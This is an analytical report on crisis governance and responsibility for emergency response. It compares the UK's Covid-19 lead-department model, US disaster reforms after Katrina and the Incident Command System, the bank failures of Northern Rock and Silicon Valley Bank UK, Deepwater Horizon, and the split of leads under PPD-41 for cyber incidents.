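In the United Kingdom, the Department of Health and Social Care was the lead government department for pandemics. The country's main forum for handling a crisis is COBR, a committee of ministers and officials chaired by the prime minister or a senior minister. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired its meetings on Covid-19 in January and February 2020 because his department had the lead.

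*Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of Baroness Heather Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes Hancock's evidence that his department was having to do things that other departments or the centre of government should have done. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, agreed that "too much was asked" of the department early on, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported. Both men had reason to blame the system, however, and Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary that in January Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response.

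If Vallance was right, Hancock accepted responsibility but could not direct the rest of the government. According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospital trusts, the first report had already found that a single department has only a limited ability to coordinate policy across government. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, could direct every department but did not take the chair until early March. Responsibility and authority therefore belonged to different people, and by the definition used here the United Kingdom had an ownership gap for more than a month. In Hallett's view, Johnson should have been chairing by 18 February at the latest.

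Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and had their own arrangements for emergencies, which they activated at very different times.

| Government | Crisis body | When it started work on Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | COBR | January |
| Scotland | Resilience Room | 29 January |
| Wales | Civil Contingencies Group | 4 February |
| Northern Ireland | Central Crisis Management Arrangements | Decision on 16 March, hub running on 26 March |

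Northern Ireland had trained more than 800 civil servants for emergency work in case the United Kingdom left the European Union without a deal, but nobody had required them to turn up. A day after ministers activated the emergency arrangements, only one person had volunteered to run the hub.

Late activation does not seem to have been the main problem. Scotland activated its crisis body 47 days before Northern Ireland did, yet Hallett blamed all four governments for failing to grasp the danger. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, she called February 2020 "a lost month". All four had known that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, and that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts was inadequate. The Inquiry added in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) that the governments of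 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had relied too much on London to lead. Their own emergency committees did not act as independent checks.

### A plan for the wrong response

The United Kingdom's governments also shared one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 with influenza in mind. Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the planning assumed the government would deal with the consequences of a pandemic rather than try to suppress it, but he objected when the Inquiry's lawyer spoke of the absence of a plan (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023*, 2023). In her statement on the Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett called the strategy outdated and said that the government had never properly tested it, did not adapt it and eventually abandoned it.

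The strategy did damage partly because a government that does not expect to stop a virus has little reason to build a large system for testing and tracing, and without one it has fewer alternatives to a lockdown. Hallett made this connection when she said that the failure to act in February made a national lockdown more likely.

The lead department also gave others "misleading assurances". The Inquiry found that these, together with a widespread belief that the country was well prepared, had made the slow start worse, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported. Other departments could trust a named owner, but that owner was mistaken. Giving the health department more power in February would have helped it carry out the wrong strategy.

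Once Johnson began chairing COBR in early March, the lead department model no longer applied and he made the main decisions. The problem then became that too many people were involved. Officials worried that COBR could not handle the whole response. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, described concerns that too many groups were "whirring around having similar conversations", duplicating work and making it unclear who was responsible. Johnson first told the Inquiry in writing that the structures had been "effective, strong and resilient". But at the public hearing he called the system "all too diffuse" and said that in future it should be clearer which meetings were for discussion and which were for decisions.

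The UK's first national lockdown began on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that by the time ministers first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one. For the last three weeks of that delay, someone who could direct the whole government had accepted responsibility for the emergency, so the lead-department model cannot explain the delay in those weeks.

### What ministers accepted and what they refused

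In her first report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, Hallett recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for "whole-system" emergencies, meaning those that affect the whole of society. She recommended that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, lead the preparations for them instead. In her second report, she wrote that the model had been "fatally flawed" as a way of responding to Covid-19.

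Ministers kept the lead department model. In its reply to the Covid Inquiry's first report, the UK Government (2025) argued that responsibility for a risk should sit with the body that has the best understanding, relationships and means of dealing with it, because no single organisation can manage every risk. It did agree to a larger role for the Cabinet Office, which it now expects to provide leadership in the most catastrophic emergencies while working closely with the lead department. The trade press was critical, as in Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

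The government's argument has some force, because the Cabinet Office cannot employ specialists in every risk. But the Inquiry wanted the centre to monitor other departments' preparations and correct their faults, which does not require expertise in every risk. The government accepted much of this. The remaining dispute is over who is accountable for the preparations and what forces the centre to take over once an emergency begins.

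The British reforms are weaker than they look. The Cabinet Office has written plans for particular catastrophes, with trigger points for when a risk might escalate, and these would have given Johnson's officials something to show him in February 2020. But the prime minister still has discretion over whether to move to a centrally led response, and Johnson had the same discretion in 2020 and used it late. A trigger helps only if someone has to act when it is reached, or at least explain in writing why not. The Inquiry also wanted the head of government or a deputy to chair the new cabinet committee on resilience, but the government gave the chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister.

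Ministers accepted more of the second report. In March 2026 the UK Government (2026) set out how it would manage its response to a pandemic. COBR would handle the first phase. The government would then consider moving to a taskforce inside the Cabinet Office, with a named senior official in charge and, by default, two cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations. The Amber Book, a rewritten crisis manual, had recommended this structure since April 2025. The structure responds to the confusion of March 2020, when nobody was sure which meeting made decisions. The government also agreed to arrange cover for a prime minister who cannot work during an emergency, as Johnson could not when he was in hospital with Covid-19 in April 2020, but it did not say who would take over.

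The government tested parts of the taskforce in September and October 2025 in Exercise Pegasus, which it described as the country's largest pandemic exercise. It promised to publish the findings in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise. HHS produced its report on Crimson Contagion in about four months, which was still too slow to change anything before the virus arrived.

### Missing owner, wrong plan or slow decision?

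In both countries, the failures that caused the longest delays happened in February, when the United States could not test for the virus and the United Kingdom was relying on a plan that did not aim to stop it. Open confusion over who was in charge mostly came in late February and March. Azar and Pence both had a claim to lead the US task force, FEMA and the states were competing for supplies, and officials in London were discussing the same issues in several separate meetings. Because the US test was already faulty in February, the confusion in March cannot have caused that failure.

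The lack of anyone in charge of the whole response explains some delays well. Federal officials knew in 2019 that HHS could not direct or pay other departments, and the president did not resolve this until the middle of March 2020. Throughout the spring, the states had neither a single buyer nor an agreed way to divide supplies. In Britain, measures outside the health service needed a decision from someone above Hancock, but for more than a month no one above him chaired the government's emergency meetings.

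Slow decisions by those in charge explain at least as much of the delay as unclear responsibility does. Azar could have pressed the CDC and the FDA to open up testing before 29 February, and Johnson had full control for three weeks before the lockdown. A statute that more clearly put each man in charge would not have shortened either delay.

Ownership may still have mattered in February, because a wrong plan can survive when nobody outside the department responsible for it has the job of questioning it. Hallett's case for an earlier central lead depends on this possibility. If Johnson had chaired a meeting on 18 February, he would have heard the same assurances from the health department, but he might also have asked the transport, education and finance ministers what they would do if 80% of the country fell ill. Their answers could have exposed the plan's weakness weeks earlier. But he did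 chair such meetings in March, and the government still took three weeks to decide on a lockdown. An earlier start would probably have gained some time, though less than the 13 or so days between 18 February and the first meeting he chaired.

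## Did clearer ownership improve later disaster responses?

After Katrina, Congress and the Pentagon tried to settle in advance who would lead the next disaster response. They already had a method for part of the job, which California firefighters had developed in the 1970s so that crews from many agencies could fight a fire under one plan. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security required federal responders, and any state or local agency that took federal emergency money, to adopt it. Katrina came a year later, so issuing the method was clearly not enough.

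### The fires of 1970

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major fires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. In *FIRESCOPE*, a Forest Service report on the research that followed, Chase (1980) judged that the fire services had cooperated well. But they used different terms and radio frequencies and organized their crews differently. Without an up-to-date picture of all the fires, nobody could ration engines sensibly among them. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* adds that too many people reported to one supervisor.

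Congress paid for research, and the seven agencies that joined it produced the Incident Command System (ICS) for running the response to a single fire. They also produced a separate coordination system for sharing engines and crews among several fires burning at once, but it had no power to give orders.

Progress was slow, even though these agencies fought the same kind of fire every year. Chase calls consensus among them "an elusive goal", and during the research they never agreed on details such as the design of the radio system. According to FIRESCOPE's own timeline, *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the partner agencies adopted common terms in 1976 and formally adopted ICS by 1980, eight years after joining the program.

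### How incident command works

1. The first qualified officer to arrive takes command and tells everybody so.
2. The commander sets objectives for the next 12 or 24 hours, and the staff turn them into a written action plan.
3. As the incident grows, the commander hands parts of the job to heads of operations, planning, logistics and finance, and closes those sections when they are no longer needed.
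4. Each supervisor directs only a few people, usually between three and seven. This number is the span of control.
5. If one agency has jurisdiction, it supplies a single commander. If several do, each sends a commander, and together they agree on one set of objectives and one plan. This is unified command.
6. When command passes to somebody else, the outgoing commander briefs the successor and announces the change.

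With a span of control of five, a commander can reach 625 people through three layers of supervisors, but a warning from any of those people must pass through three supervisors before the commander hears it.

Unified command preserves unity of command because only the people at the top share the job, and each firefighter still has one boss. It also gives no one legal power over another agency. Chase writes that unless agencies agree otherwise, each keeps its legal responsibility and full command within its own jurisdiction. ICS is therefore an agreement about how to use existing authority.

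### One incident: the Pentagon, 11 September 2001

American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon at 9.38 a.m. Three authorities could claim to be in charge of the response. The building is in Arlington County, Virginia, so fighting the fire was the county fire department's job. The Secretary of Defense controls the building, and a presidential directive gave the Justice Department and the FBI responsibility for handling terrorist attacks.

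According to Arlington County's after-action report, the fire department had established a command within four minutes. Battalion Chief Bob Cornwell took charge first and soon handed over to a more senior officer, Assistant Chief James Schwartz. When the department's head, Edward Plaugher, arrived, he left Schwartz in command and kept the press and other distractions away from him. FBI agent Chris Combs arrived moments after Schwartz and joined him as the FBI's representative.

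Schwartz added an operations section around midday, then planning and logistics. At 6 p.m. he called every organization to a meeting in the Pentagon's press briefing room, explained ICS, and moved from single to unified command. The new command team included the fire department, the county police, the FBI, the military and FEMA, and met four times a day. The fire department kept the final say, although nobody has it under pure unified command. After ten days of fire and rescue work, the FBI took command on 21 September, and the Defense Department got the site back a week later.

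The response also had problems. The county's dispatch chief had asked three neighboring fire departments to each send the same small set of vehicles and hold them a short distance away. Two did so, but the District of Columbia's department went straight to the building with about three times the force requested and kept its own command throughout. So many other units turned up uninvited that Schwartz's staff sent two firefighters around the grounds on foot to write down who was there. The FBI's senior staff moved to a separate center, and for a time the command post had no full-time senior FBI officer. Schwartz asked for Combs back on 13 September.

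The county was reviewing its own response and praised it generously, but it also made 235 recommendations and acknowledged some luck. The department's chiefs happened to be nearby, and nine units were already on the road to an apartment fire that turned out to be over. The preparation probably mattered more. Combs, a former New York firefighter, had taught at the local fire academies and knew the chiefs. The region's governments had adopted a common version of ICS six months before the attack, and their emergency services regularly worked together on presidential inaugurations and summits. Four years later, agencies at the Superdome shared a building, but that was not enough.

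### Where it works and where it struggles

The Pentagon was a favorable case because it involved a fire at one site and people who knew each other. Moynihan (2007), in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, compared it with two California wildfires, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and Katrina, using after-action reports, interviews and testimony. He found that incident command takes time to set up, so it struggles when a crisis changes fast or does most of its damage at the start. Large crises make this worse because they bring in more organizations and disable the local responders and telephones that the system depends on. The organizations at the center need to be highly capable, since their weakness affects everyone else. Trust also matters, even though the organization chart looks military. People who knew and trusted each other made decisions faster and shifted less blame.

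Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied nine disasters in which FEMA's urban search and rescue teams had worked. (NIMS, the National Incident Management System, is the federal standard that made ICS compulsory.) They concluded that ICS is useful for a range of emergency tasks and works best when its users already form a community, the work is routine to them and few new groups form on the spot. They wrote that as a principle for managing whole disasters, it "probably will not succeed as intended." Search and rescue teams train together to a common standard, so if ICS had limits even among them, it is likely to have more among church volunteers and county welfare offices. Moynihan reports that experienced incident commanders also found it hard to bring in officials from outside the fire service.

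Both studies rest on a few cases not chosen at random, and much of Moynihan's evidence comes from participants. The studies are still the best reason to doubt the assumption behind the 2004 rule, that a system built for brush fires suits any emergency. Moynihan wrote that this assumption lacked strong evidence, but that no review of Katrina had questioned the basic wisdom of ICS.

ICS deals with overlap and handovers once people have gathered in one place, but it does much less about recognition. In the invented cyber attack, three well-run incident commands could work without learning about each other. ICS allows for an area command over several incidents, but somebody first has to notice that they are connected.

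### What Congress changed after Katrina

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act became law on 4 October 2006. According to findings put before the U.S. House of Representatives that year, the creation of the Department of Homeland Security had added an extra layer of management between the president and FEMA. Congress kept FEMA in the department but strengthened the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina*, the Act created new leadership posts, set requirements for holding them, and returned some of the work FEMA had lost. It also made FEMA's administrator the president's principal adviser on emergency management.

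The best-known change was to the pull system. The Senate's version of the *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006* (U.S. Congress, 2006) proposed letting the president send accelerated help in a major disaster "in the absence of a specific request". The final law kept this power, and most of its changes to the Stafford Act took effect immediately (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

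This power applies only after the president has declared a disaster, which normally still requires a request from the governor. It then removes the need for further requests. In 2005 the Catastrophic Incident Annex already allowed Chertoff to send help without being asked. A lawyer might have worried that the annex was only a plan, and the 2006 statute removed that objection. But even with the statute, Chertoff would still have had to decide to send help.

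The National Response Framework replaced the National Response Plan in 2008. The glossary of the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) describes it as a single plan for every kind of hazard, covering both federal support to state, local and tribal managers and direct federal action. Its most useful change was to drop the label "Incident of National Significance". Under the old plan, the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinated the federal response to any incident with that label. Every disaster that the president declared received it automatically, as Moynihan notes, yet Chertoff still formally announced that Katrina was one the day after landfall. The framework is always in effect, so nobody has to work out whether it has been activated.

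The reformers took longer to deal with the role of the Principal Federal Official, the Secretary's representative in the field. In July 2006, after the first round of revisions, Domestic Preparedness' *Emergency Management Archives* still listed the official's duties and authority among the plan's significant weaknesses. The Act barred the official from directing or replacing the incident command, so the official could at least no longer claim to be a second commander.

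### One officer, two commissions

In 2005 Blanco refused to let one officer lead both the Louisiana Guard and the active-duty troops. A dual-status commander leads both kinds of troops on terms that governors have been willing to accept. The officer, usually from the state's own Guard, holds both a state and a federal commission, and the governor and the president must both consent to the appointment. The commander gives orders to Guard soldiers on the governor's behalf and to federal soldiers on the president's, and the two chains of command remain legally separate. A law passed at the end of 2011 made this the usual arrangement when both forces help in a disaster.

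This is close to what Bush offered Blanco, except that the commander is a Guard officer from the state, who already knows its people and procedures. The commander still has no way to resolve conflicting orders from the governor and the president.

### Sandy, Maria and Helene

All the reforms were in force for three later hurricanes. Sandy came ashore in New Jersey on 29 October 2012, and Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. Helene reached Florida on 26 September 2024 and flooded the mountains of western North Carolina the next day.

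| Storm | First presidential emergency declaration | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Katrina, 2005 (Louisiana) | Two days before landfall | More than 1,500, all states |
| Sandy, 2012 (New York and New Jersey) | The day before landfall | About 160, all states |
| Maria, 2017 (Puerto Rico) | Two days before landfall | 2,975 (estimate) |
| Helene, 2024 (North Carolina) | The day before the floods | About 250, all states |

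The death counts are not all comparable. The figure for Maria comes from researchers at George Washington University, who compared deaths over about six months with the number expected without the storm. The earlier official count was 64. Applying the same method to the other disasters would probably raise their totals too.

In all four disasters the president made the first declaration before the worst of the damage, so the formal request for help did not cause the delays. The rules were nearly the same for the last three storms, so they cannot explain why the response to Maria went so much worse than the response to Sandy.

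Local capacity explains more of the difference between the responses to Sandy and Maria. New York City has some of the largest police and fire departments in the world, and convoys could reach it by road from states that Sandy had spared. Maria was the third major hurricane to hit American territory in four weeks, after Harvey and Irma. FEMA had already sent most of the stock in its Puerto Rico warehouse to the Virgin Islands for Irma. When its deployments peaked that October, more than half of the deployed staff were working in jobs that FEMA had not certified them as qualified to do. All of Puerto Rico lost power, supplies had to arrive by ship or plane, and federal workers took on jobs that a state or territory would normally do itself.

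Traces of the old problem remained. The Pentagon did not send a three-star general to lead its forces in Puerto Rico until eight days after Maria's landfall. During Sandy, several states had dual-status commanders, but each commander's authority stopped at the state line, and no single officer coordinated federal troops across the region. After Helene, President Biden ordered 1,000 active-duty soldiers to North Carolina on 2 October, five days after the floods, although the state has one of the Army's largest bases. The ownership explanation predicts that troops will be ready but waiting for an order. But the North Carolina Guard was already at work, and the floods had washed out many of the roads, so it is unclear how much faster the soldiers could have reached the cut-off valleys.

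How much of the local government is still working the morning after a storm seems to matter more than the storm's size. Sandy's winds covered a larger area than Katrina's, but Sandy killed about a tenth as many people.

This comparison cannot show how much the 2006 Act achieved. FEMA had more money and more experienced leaders during Sandy than in 2005, and New York was better prepared than New Orleans, so any of these differences could explain the better response. Maria is more informative because the law stayed the same while FEMA's staff and supplies ran short, and the response got worse. That supports those who stress capacity, but it does not show that the reforms were useless. By Helene, one commander could lead both National Guard and federal troops in North Carolina, and there was no repeat of the week Blanco and Bush spent arguing over command.

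### FEMA in 2026

President Trump began his second term by saying that he might get rid of FEMA, and in January 2025 he set up a council to review it. In May 2025 his administration removed FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, a day after Hamilton told Congress that abolishing the agency would not be in the public interest. A year later, Trump was expected to nominate Hamilton to lead FEMA again, according to a headline alongside *World Cup 2026*, a column in the homeland-security trade publication HSToday.

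FEMA lost roughly a tenth of its staff in the first half of 2025. That summer Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, required her own approval for contracts above $100,000. Critics blamed the rule for the late arrival of federal search teams after the Texas floods in July, which the department denied. According to an HSToday headline, the department later cancelled the policy. It was clear who owned those decisions, but critics complained that one busy person had to make all of them, which is the danger of having a central lead.

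The review council reported in May 2026. NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a summary from an association of local special districts, lists its main proposals:

- A block grant would replace the seven-phase process by which FEMA reimburses governments for repairs.
- Survivors would get a single direct payment.
- FEMA would become a "payer of last resort".
- A national catalog would list search and rescue and other response teams at every level of government.

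FEMA took public comments on the report until 8 June. The larger changes would need Congress to amend the Stafford Act. Meanwhile, FEMA was preparing for the hurricane season under the old rules. In late May, FEMA (2026) described months of preparation by more than 270 members of its incident management teams and 18 federal coordinating officers.

The command system, NIMS, looks more likely to last than FEMA. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) reminds staff that the law still requires the department to use NIMS, so a federal ranger and a county fire chief should still share a vocabulary whatever happens to FEMA.

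The council's plan would shift more of the cost and more of the decisions to the states. This makes ownership clearer, because a governor who already has the money can act without waiting for anyone, and receiving it in advance could make acting early less expensive. But states would bear more of the expense if the federal government were only the payer of last resort, and a state that gets a grant the week of a storm can't use it to hire engineers who already know the county. California, which has used incident command since the 1970s, would probably manage, but Puerto Rico could not have in 2017. A plan that relies on the states therefore needs a provision for disasters that leave a state or territory unable to respond.

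## Fixes in finance, oil spills, cyber security and epidemic control

Outside disaster relief, governments have changed who is responsible for failing banks, oil spills, cyber attacks and epidemics after something went badly wrong, and each new arrangement was later tested in a real emergency. The measure is again the time from warning to binding decision.

### Northern Rock and the three-way arrangement

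In the 2000s three bodies looked after financial stability in the United Kingdom. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England watched the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for the law. They set out this division in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006). One of its four principles was to avoid duplication, which Landau had defended, so that no authority would second-guess another.

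The Treasury had no part in the other two bodies' daily work, and they decided whether it needed to know about a problem. If a rescue looked possible, they had to tell the Treasury immediately, and each would then send its own assessment. Only the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, could authorise a rescue. The authorities also had arrangements for choosing which of them would lead on a particular problem, but the memorandum did not specify who would lead if a bank was failing.

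Northern Rock was the United Kingdom's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with more than £100 billion in assets. It raised much of its money from other banks and investors, and in August 2007 that funding dried up. The company asked the Bank of England for emergency help. The BBC reported the request at 8.30 p.m. on Thursday 13 September, before the authorities had announced anything, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. Officials finished the terms overnight and published them at 7 a.m., too late to reassure savers. Queues formed outside the branches, and the country had its first run on a bank by ordinary savers since Victorian times.

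Savers withdrew about a fifth of their deposits in three days. On Monday 17 September the Treasury said it would guarantee the deposits, which ended the queues, but savers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The Treasury Committee thought that the authorities should have announced the loan within hours of deciding on it, and that senior officials should have planned the guarantee in advance. It concluded that the arrangements "lack a clear leadership structure" but advised against dismantling them. It wanted one authority to have power over failing banks, but not the FSA, because it saw value in some tension between regulators.

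The authorities had known about the gap for three years. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) records that their crisis rehearsals since 2004 had shown a need to work out how an insolvent bank whose failure threatened others would be dealt with, "and by whom". The Treasury did not treat this as a priority while the economy was doing well. It started a project in early 2007, with a consultation paper due that autumn, but officials ran out of time to fix the problem, as they did after the American pandemic exercise of 2019.

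Even a clear leader would have had few good options in September 2007. British law treated a failed bank like any other failed company, so savers would have lost access to their money for months. Northern Rock could not repay everyone in an orderly way either, because it closed accounts by hand. It estimated that this would take 10 to 12 weeks and that a quarter of the payments would be wrong. No law allowed the government to take the bank over, so the Treasury guaranteed up to £51 billion of its liabilities and waited for a private buyer, but none came. Parliament passed an emergency act in February 2008, and the Treasury nationalised the bank on 22 February, 161 days after the run began. This ownership failure looks most like underlap, since nobody held the decisive power.

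A shortage of staff made it worse. The Treasury team changed leaders twice, which some of the people it dealt with found difficult. But the auditors praised the Treasury for putting one very senior official, the second permanent secretary, in charge once it understood the size of the crisis.

Another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble in September 2008. The same three authorities dealt with it, but now the emergency act let the Treasury take over a bank or transfer it to a new owner. The National Audit Office considered these powers crucial to how quickly the Treasury acted. This case comes close to separating the rival explanations, because the division of responsibility had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because the authorities had been watching Bradford & Bingley before it failed and had just spent months learning the work on Northern Rock.

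### What the law of 2009 and 2012 changed

The Banking Act 2009 made the special powers permanent and gave most of them to the Bank of England. The Financial Services Act 2012 then broke up the FSA and moved bank supervision to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank.

| Question | Rules in September 2007 | Rules in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the response to a failing bank? | Depends on the problem | The Bank of England |
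| Who decides on public money? | The Chancellor | The Chancellor and the Treasury |
| When must the Treasury hear about it? | When the Bank or the FSA sees that a rescue may be necessary | When the Bank sees a material risk to public funds |
| Is that duty law? | No, it is in a memorandum | Yes |
| Who can sell or take over a failing bank? | Nobody | The Bank, or the Treasury if the state is to own it |

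The 2012 act requires the Bank to notify the Treasury "immediately", and to put the notice in writing, if the Treasury might reasonably be expected to give a bank financial help, if an authority might use its powers over failing banks in a way that costs public money, or if the deposit insurance scheme might need a government loan. Once the Bank has given notice, the Treasury can order it to act if, after consulting the Bank, the Treasury is satisfied that there is a serious threat to financial stability.

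The 2006 memorandum already told the Bank and the FSA to speak up immediately if a rescue might be needed, and the new duty still applies only when the Bank considers the risk material. But an official who waits for more proof now risks breaking the law. A later revision, HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025), removes two more reasons to wait. The duty applies regardless of the amount of money at stake, and if the Treasury notices a problem first, it can ask the Bank to consider whether the problem requires a notice.

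### One weekend in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank UK was the British subsidiary of a Californian bank, and its customers were mostly technology and life-science companies. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion. Bailey (2023), the governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that the British bank held £9.6 billion in deposits at the close of business on Thursday, £7.9 billion by 1.30 p.m. on Friday and £6.7 billion by the end of that day. It lost 30% of its deposits in one day, a larger share than Northern Rock lost in three days.

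The subsidiary paid everyone who asked, but it ended the day with £335 million in cash. Customers had been withdrawing about £300 million an hour that morning, so at that pace the cash would have lasted little more than an hour on Monday before the bank had to sell more investments. It also relied on its parent's computer systems to make payments.

At 2.15 p.m. on Friday American officials told the PRA by telephone that they were closing the parent. At 11 p.m. the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, "absent any meaningful further information". Insurance covered only 4.6% of the deposits, so most of the money would have been stuck. But potential buyers also learned from the announcement that the bank was for sale and that they had until Monday. Bids were due on Sunday evening, and HSBC's was the only credible one. Bailey told the Treasury Committee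 (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the Bank could not be sure of a sale until about 4 a.m. on Monday. At 7 a.m. it announced that HSBC had bought the subsidiary for £1, less than 65 hours after the call from the United States.

The division of labour held up. The Bank of England ran the sale and consulted the Treasury, as the law required. HSBC wanted an exemption from ring-fencing, the rules that separate ordinary banking from riskier business, and a Treasury minister laid the change before Parliament that same Monday. The Bank's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) puts the professional fees at £411,000, and the sale used no public money. The three authorities had spent nearly £27 million on professional fees for Northern Rock.

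Officials gave slightly different reasons for dropping the insolvency plan. Bailey attributed the change to the arrival of a credible buyer. The minister, Andrew Griffith, agreed about the buyer in HM Treasury's *Silicon Valley Bank UK* (2023), but added that the weekend had made the risks to the technology companies that banked there clear. The Bank had correctly judged on Friday that the subsidiary did not matter much to other banks, but the Treasury had reason to care about the customers as well. A second body with a different outlook may have been useful, even though only one body ran the operation.

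Besides the law, it helped that the subsidiary was solvent and had only about £8.8 billion in assets by then, less than a tenth of Northern Rock's. Bailey told MPs that rescuing an insolvent bank over a weekend is "immeasurably harder". He also said that the case would have been much more difficult if the British operation had still been a branch of the American bank, as it was until July 2022. It also helped that there was a buyer. When asked what he would have done without one, Griffith replied that the authorities plan for a range of outcomes.

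The weekend also didn't really test the duty to notify, because both bodies knew about the failure on Friday and nobody needed public money. The Bank gave more credit to its advance planning, which included a preferred way to handle each bank's failure and exercises with the American authorities. It was assessing its own work, but the speed is hard to explain otherwise. Such planning had not always impressed outsiders. In 2015 a parliamentary committee called for "war games" involving the Treasury, the Bank and the regulator responsible for conduct, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash*. A Treasury spokesman answered that the committee had "entirely missed the point", according to Public Finance's *Treasury ‘not prepared for future crisis’, PASC warns*.

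### Oil spills: an owner without the equipment

The American law on oil spills went further than the British law on banks, because it put one official in charge of everyone else. It was a response to the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The rules at the time left the cleanup to the polluter. A Coast Guard officer, the federal on-scene coordinator, could monitor the company and take over if it did badly, but the federal fund for this held only a few million dollars. Exxon eventually spent about $2 billion on the cleanup.

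Alyeska, the consortium that ran the oil terminal, was responsible for the first response. It had promised in its plan to have equipment at the scene in about five hours, but its barge was out of service and the crew took more than twice as long. Exxon then took over. During the few calm days before a storm spread the oil, Exxon, the state and the Coast Guard argued about whether to use chemical dispersants.

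When a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires the president to direct all federal, state and private work to remove the oil. In practice, an on-scene coordinator from the Coast Guard does this at sea, and one from the Environmental Protection Agency does it inland. The act also made money immediately available from a trust fund, which then recovers its costs from the polluter. Owners of tankers and offshore wells had to write plans for their worst possible spill and show that they could get the equipment to deal with it.

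The largest test came on 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and left BP's well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. It was clear which law applied, and the Coast Guard led the response from the start. On 1 May the administration named Admiral Thad Allen, who had taken over the federal response to Hurricane Katrina, as national commander. The well still leaked until 15 July.

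The well lay a mile under the sea, and only the oil industry had the machines and engineers to work there. When reporters asked Allen why the government did not push BP aside, he asked what it would replace BP with. The government also depended on BP for information. For weeks officials worked with an estimate of 5,000 barrels escaping a day, but government scientists later put the initial rate at around 62,000. The national commission that investigated the spill thought the low estimates might have hampered attempts to plug the well. By June a team led by the energy secretary, Steven Chu, was checking and approving BP's decisions, but the team had taken weeks to assemble.

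The plans that the 1990 act required had not supplied the missing capacity. Federal regulators had approved BP's plan for the Gulf, although it listed walruses among the local wildlife, which suggests that somebody had copied it from an Arctic plan. It also claimed that BP could recover nearly half a million barrels of oil a day. During the three-month spill, skimming ships collected about 3% of the oil.

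State officials contested the coordinator's control as well. Governors and parish presidents on the Gulf Coast were used to hurricanes, when the federal government helps at a state's request. Oil spill law instead put the federal coordinator in charge, and many of them did not accept it. Governor Bobby Jindal of Louisiana demanded a chain of sand barriers offshore, although federal experts doubted they would work. The coordinators gave in, and BP agreed to pay $360 million for the barriers. The commission found they had caught very little oil. BP had also given four Gulf states $25 million each, which they could spend without asking the coordinator.

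In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the 1990 act settled which body would act but did much less to improve that body's chance of success. A tanker spill in shallow water would have been a fairer comparison with *Exxon Valdez*, because the Coast Guard and its contractors own skimmers and floating barriers. Deepwater Horizon is still the better warning about emergencies that originate in a company's own technology.

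### Cyber attacks: three leads for one incident

President Obama chose a different arrangement for cyber attacks. In 2014 hackers had broken into Sony Pictures, and in 2015 the government discovered that others had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from its own personnel office. Several agencies had a role after such attacks, and companies complained that they did not know which one to call. Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), issued in July 2016, split the lead by task:

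- The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation of the attackers.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the help given to the victim.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence about the threat.

When an incident is "significant", meaning likely to cause demonstrable harm to matters such as national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which works somewhat like a unified command. Officials use a scale from 0 to 5 to help them decide whether an incident is significant (level 3 or above), but they still have to judge which level applies. None of the three lead agencies can give orders to the other two, so disagreements go to the White House.

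The first major test showed that the arrangement could start quickly. On 13 December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the software the same day, and within days the FBI, CISA and the intelligence office had announced a coordination group. However, the updates had been carrying the code since the spring. Up to 18,000 customers had installed it, and the hackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye discovered the hackers after they had stolen from it. PPD-41 divides up the work after somebody notices an attack, and nobody in government had noticed this one for about nine months.

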